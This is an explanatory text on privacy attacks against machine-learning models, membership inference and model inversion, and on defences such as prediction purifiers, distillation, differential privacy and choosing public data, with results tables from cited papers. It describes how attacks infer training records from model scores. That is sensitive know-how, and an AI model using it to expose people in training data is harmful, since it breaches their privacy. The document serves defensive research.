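Some attackers don't want a model to misbehave. They want to learn about the people in its data. Suppose the firm runs a classifier that recognises faces and returns confidence scores, one probability for each person it knows. In a membership inference attack, the attacker has somebody's record and wants to find out whether it was in the training set. If the model belongs to a hospital, the answer could reveal that the person was a patient there. In a model inversion attack, the attacker sees only the scores and tries to reconstruct the picture that produced them. (The reconstructions used for model repair could show any typical member of a class, whereas this attack aims at one particular input.)

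Membership inference works because models are usually more confident and more accurate on examples they trained on. The simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training set whenever the classifier labels it correctly. If half of the tested records really were in the training set, the attack's accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(a_{train}-a_{test}),$$

where the two terms in brackets are the classifier's accuracy on training and new data. For a face classifier that scores 100% and 77.7%, the attack is right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stronger attacks train a second network to recognise the scores that training examples typically produce.

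### Rewriting the confidence scores

Yang, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification*, built a purifier that rewrites scores instead of images. It is an autoencoder, a network G that compresses a list of scores and then rebuilds it. The defender trains it on the scores F(x) that the classifier F gives to a reference set of images x from outside its training set, minimising

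$$\lVert G(F(x))-F(x)\rVert+\lambda\,L\bigl(G(F(x)),\,\arg\max F(x)\bigr).$$

The first term keeps the rebuilt scores close to the originals, and the second keeps the highest-scoring class the same. Because G has learned only the patterns of unfamiliar images, it rebuilds the scores of training images to look like those of unfamiliar ones. Two other networks are trained alongside G, one to reconstruct the images from the rebuilt scores and the other to tell rebuilt scores from real ones, while G is trained to make both fail.

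The 2020 purifier had no effect on the simple attack that relies only on whether the label is right. The group's later version, described in *Purifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), therefore deliberately gives some training examples the wrong label, so that the classifier is no more accurate on training data than on new data.

Both papers test the purifier after training it on a classifier's scores for outside data. They use CIFAR-10 images for a classifier that recognises 530 people, and randomly generated records for one that sorts shoppers into 100 groups by which of 600 products they bought. Each table cell gives, in per cent, the classifier's accuracy and then the accuracy of a membership attack that uses both the scores and the correct label.

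| Classifier and purifier | No defence | Matched reference data | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 version | 77.7 / 69.3 | 77.5 / 58.1 | 50.3 / 61.5 |
| Faces, 2022 version | 77.7 / 69.3 | 77.5 / 51.6 | 40.1 / 54.5 |
| Purchases, 2020 version | 84.4 / 70.4 | 84.2 / 58.1 | 7.7 / 63.0 |
| Purchases, 2022 version | 84.4 / 70.4 | 83.2 / 51.7 | 7.8 / 51.6 |

Training on outside data preserved most of the protection but left the classifiers nearly useless. Similarly, against model inversion, the 2020 purifier raised the error of reconstructed faces about fourfold whether it was trained on matched data or on CIFAR-10. This protection is not much of an achievement, because a defence that returned random scores would also stop both attacks.

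Yang and colleagues explain that the purifier cannot extract useful patterns from scores on outside data. A face classifier has to divide its probability among 530 people even when the image shows a frog, and the resulting scores contain little information about how it tells those people apart. Some of the 530 may never receive the highest score for any CIFAR-10 image, in which case the purifier is not trained to keep them as the top prediction. The scores for a real face are unlike anything in the purifier's training data, and the purifier probably replaces them with the most similar pattern it has learned.

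An image purifier avoids this problem because it learns from the public images themselves. Photographs of flowers and frogs both have edges, shading and smooth areas, regardless of what the victim model predicts for them. A prediction purifier learns only from the victim model's predictions, which mean little if the inputs are unlike the model's training data. Predictions on outside images can still be useful. Distillation with Tiny ImageNet photographs preserved the accuracy of backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers, probably because those photographs resemble CIFAR-10's classes far more than frogs resemble faces.

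The two tests are also extreme. Random records are noise rather than public data, and neither paper trained a purifier on photographs of other people's faces, which would be the obvious choice for a real defender. In the same experiments, however, the attacker trained the inversion network on CelebA's photographs of celebrities to reconstruct faces from another collection.

A firm defending its own classifier may not need outside data for this defence. The 2022 purifier worked about as well when it learned from the classifier's own training records as it did with 20,000 matched purchase records. With the training records, accuracy was 84.2% and attack accuracy was 52.3%. The purifier also worked about as well with only 5,000 matched records.

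### Distillation through unlabelled data

The firm could also keep the original model secret and release a student model never trained on the private records. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2019) proposed this defence, distillation for membership privacy, in *Membership Privacy for Machine Learning Models Through Knowledge Transfer*. As in model repair, the student learns to reproduce a teacher's probabilities for unlabelled reference examples. Here the teacher is trained on the private data without protection, and the student has the same design as the teacher.

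Against an attack that could inspect the model's weights, the defence cut the attack's accuracy on hospital records from Texas from 84% to 55%, and the model's accuracy stayed at about 49%. On the purchase records, the attack's accuracy fell from 77% to 55%, and the model's fell by two percentage points.

In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's main experiments, the reference set came from the same dataset as the private records, although *Knowledge Cross-Distillation for Membership Privacy* (2021) describes it as public. Their results therefore do not measure the effect of a distribution gap. They also tried synthetic CIFAR-10 images from a generator trained on the private images. The student's accuracy was 57.5% with 37,500 synthetic images and 65.0% with 25,000 real ones, and the attack stayed close to guessing in both cases.

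The choice of reference examples affects both privacy and accuracy. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr recommend examples on which the teacher's probabilities p have low entropy,

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,$$

which means that the teacher is nearly certain of the class. It would probably give the same answer if any one private record were missing, so the answer reveals little about that record. When they sorted purchase records by entropy and trained a student on each block of 10,000, higher entropy made the student more accurate but also easier to attack. A firm can calculate the entropy for public images without labels, although a teacher can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar images, which would make them poor lessons for the student.

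Later attacks showed that the average results hide a lot of leakage. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, trained many models with and without a given record, then compared how likely a student's scores were in each case:

$$\Lambda=\frac{p_{in}(\text{scores})}{p_{out}(\text{scores})}.$$

A high ratio suggests that the record was in the teacher's training set. On CIFAR-10, distillation lowered the attack's accuracy by less than eight percentage points for 5% of the teacher's images. Many records got almost no protection, even though the student was not trained on them.

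The information travels through the teacher's answers about other images. In one case, Jagielski and colleagues used the teacher's answers on ten other images to infer, with 73% accuracy, whether a picture of a red parrot was in its training set. Only two of the ten showed birds. The others had similar red hues, and training on the parrot made the teacher's answers on them slightly more bird-like. Using public images of other classes would therefore not necessarily stop the leak.

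Leakage increases when the student's training data is more similar to the teacher's. When Jagielski and colleagues put near-duplicates of the teacher's images back into the student's set, the attack on those images became stronger, so a firm should remove close matches before distilling. Using images from a different source might reduce leakage further, but in this test the teacher's and student's images both came from CIFAR-10. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that raising the temperature, which evens out the teacher's probabilities, reduced leakage, while Jagielski and colleagues found slightly more leakage at higher temperatures.

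Outside data can help the attacker too. *Leaky Students* (2026) attacks language models that learn from a teacher's feedback on their own answers. The attack uses reference models that the attacker trains for comparison. It still worked on all five mathematics models when the attacker trained the reference models on a different collection of mathematics problems.

### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the public data

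Differential privacy replaces such tests with a proof. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes S,

$$P[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[A(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

The failure allowance δ is tiny, such as 0.00001. If we ignore it, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the training set can become at most 73% sure when ε is 1, and at most 99.97% sure when ε is 8.

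The standard method, DP-SGD, caps the length of each record's gradient at every training step and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. The noise affects every weight, so its overall size grows with the square root of the number of weights, and in a large model it can obscure the signal from the data.

Public data can help in two ways. The firm can pretrain the model on it and use the private records only for fine-tuning. In a method called pre-conditioning, the firm can also use gradients from public data to find a small number of directions in which the weights usually need to move, then concentrate the private training on those directions. If the model has a million weights and the firm uses 1,000 directions, the total noise in those directions is about 1/32 of the total noise across all the weights.

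In both cases, the guarantee for the private records holds whatever public data is used, because the method limits and masks each private gradient in the same way. Unsuitable or malicious public data can still make the model inaccurate. The earlier defences in this section have no proven guarantee, so a change of data can affect their protection as well as their accuracy.

The differential privacy guarantee doesn't cover people in the public data, who are unlikely to consider the model private if it leaks their details. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) gives the example of a company that fine-tunes the language model GPT-2 on private messages with strong differential privacy. The model can still complete the phone number of a man called Peter W., because his number was on a web page in GPT-2's original training data.

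### Measuring the fit

Gu, Kamath and Wu (2023), in *Choosing Public Datasets for Private Machine Learning via Gradient Subspace Distance*, offer a way to compare public datasets. They feed a batch of private and a batch of public examples to the same untrained or pretrained model, give both random labels, and find the k main directions of each batch's gradients. If θ₁ to θ_k are the angles between the two sets of directions, the distance is

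$$d=\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sin^2\theta_i\Bigr)^{1/2}.$$

It is zero when the public gradients span the same directions as the private ones. Unlike the Fréchet Inception Distance, it depends on the model the firm wants to train.

For a pre-conditioning method called GEP, they prove that the expected excess error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{k\log(1/\delta)}}{n\varepsilon}+\frac{\sqrt{p\log(1/\delta)}}{n\varepsilon}\,\bar d,$$

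where n is the number of private records, p the number of weights, and d̄ a measure of mismatch that grows with the distance. With a good match, the error depends mostly on the small number k. With a poor one, the huge number p comes back in. The proof assumes a convex error function, which neural networks don't have, so the experiments matter more.

Gu and colleagues trained models privately on chest X-rays. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a disease above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 50%. Distances are in brackets. The two columns use different models, and the model in the right column was pretrained on other images.

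| Extra public data | Pre-conditioning | Further pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Same X-ray collection | 69.0 (0.15) | 73.0 (0.44) |
| Other chest X-rays | 66.6 (0.36) | 71.9 (0.59) |
| None | 64.9 | 70.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.8 (0.55) | 70.8 (0.98) |

Using CIFAR-100 as the public data ruined the pre-conditioned model but barely affected the pretrained one. Pre-conditioning uses the public data at every step, whereas pretraining uses it only to set the starting point, which the private data can then correct. By this distance measure, public data from a different source can be closer to the private data than data from the same source. For private training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 was closer than held-out CIFAR-10 images and gave one point more accuracy.

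The distance has weaknesses. Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, point out that random labels hide any difference between collections with the same kind of images but different diagnoses. Gu and colleagues also computed the distance without privacy protection in their experiments, and they did not test the private version they describe.

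Chen and colleagues' own method, DP-MixMin, learns how much of each public dataset to use. It trains a small model f_i on each one and searches for the weights λ_i, adding up to one, that minimise the error of the blended prediction on private examples:

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\mathbb{E}\,L\Bigl(\sum_i\lambda_i f_i(x),\,y\Bigr).$$

Only the few numbers λ_i depend on private data at this stage, so DP-SGD can learn them with little noise. The firm then pretrains on the chosen mixture and fine-tunes on private records that it did not use for the search, so the overall ε is the larger of the ε values for the search and the fine-tuning, rather than their sum.

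The experiments used emails from 148 Enron employees and 16 collections of public text. At ε = 1, an equal mixture of the collections gave a perplexity of 19.9 and the learned mixture gave 16.8, where lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. The equal mixture reached only 18.2 at ε = 5, so choosing better public data helped more than relaxing the privacy limit fivefold. On chest X-rays at ε = 1, the learned mixture raised the average AUC by 0.033 to 0.037, depending on the public collection.

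The search needs privacy protection. When Chen and colleagues removed its noise, an audit with planted records showed that the weights alone could leak enough information to imply an ε of at least 5.6. With the noise, the audit never found an ε above 0.13.

### Benchmarks that flatter public data

Tramèr and colleagues argue that the usual tests exaggerate how much public data helps. Every class in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet learns to recognise cats and airplanes before it sees any "private" image. CLIP reaches 96.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without training on it, which gives the CIFAR-10 images perfect privacy. On ImageNet, private training from scratch reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8, while a model pretrained on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

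Sensitive data may differ greatly from data on the public web. Tramèr and colleagues cite a large pretrained model that scored 59.6% on a medical image test, only slightly better than guessing. They call a world in which public data covers most sensitive tasks "Transfermania" and one in which it doesn't "Privacyland". They say that only tests on realistic sensitive data can show which world we live in.

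A theoretical result supports the worry about mismatch between pretraining and private data. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) analyses a small network whose private data is a rotated version of its pretraining data, and finds that the error after private fine-tuning grows with the angle of rotation.

Many recent experiments still use public data that closely resembles the private data. *Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Public Data* (2025) uses Amazon product reviews to guide private training on film reviews. *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) trains a hypernetwork, a network that produces the parameters of another model, on over a million small public datasets drawn from ImageNet. Its results suggest that the hypernetwork can beat DP-SGD on private CIFAR-10 data, especially when that data is scarce, but Tramèr and colleagues criticise this pairing of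 ImageNet with CIFAR-10.

The medical evidence is more encouraging than it was in 2022. An updated version of Tramèr and colleagues' paper cites work in which models pretrained on large general image collections came close to the best non-private results on chest X-rays. That work didn't compare them with private training from scratch, so the contribution of the public images is unclear. Chen and colleagues made that comparison and found that pretraining on public X-rays helped. These results don't show how much a hospital would gain from pretraining if its images have no close public counterpart.
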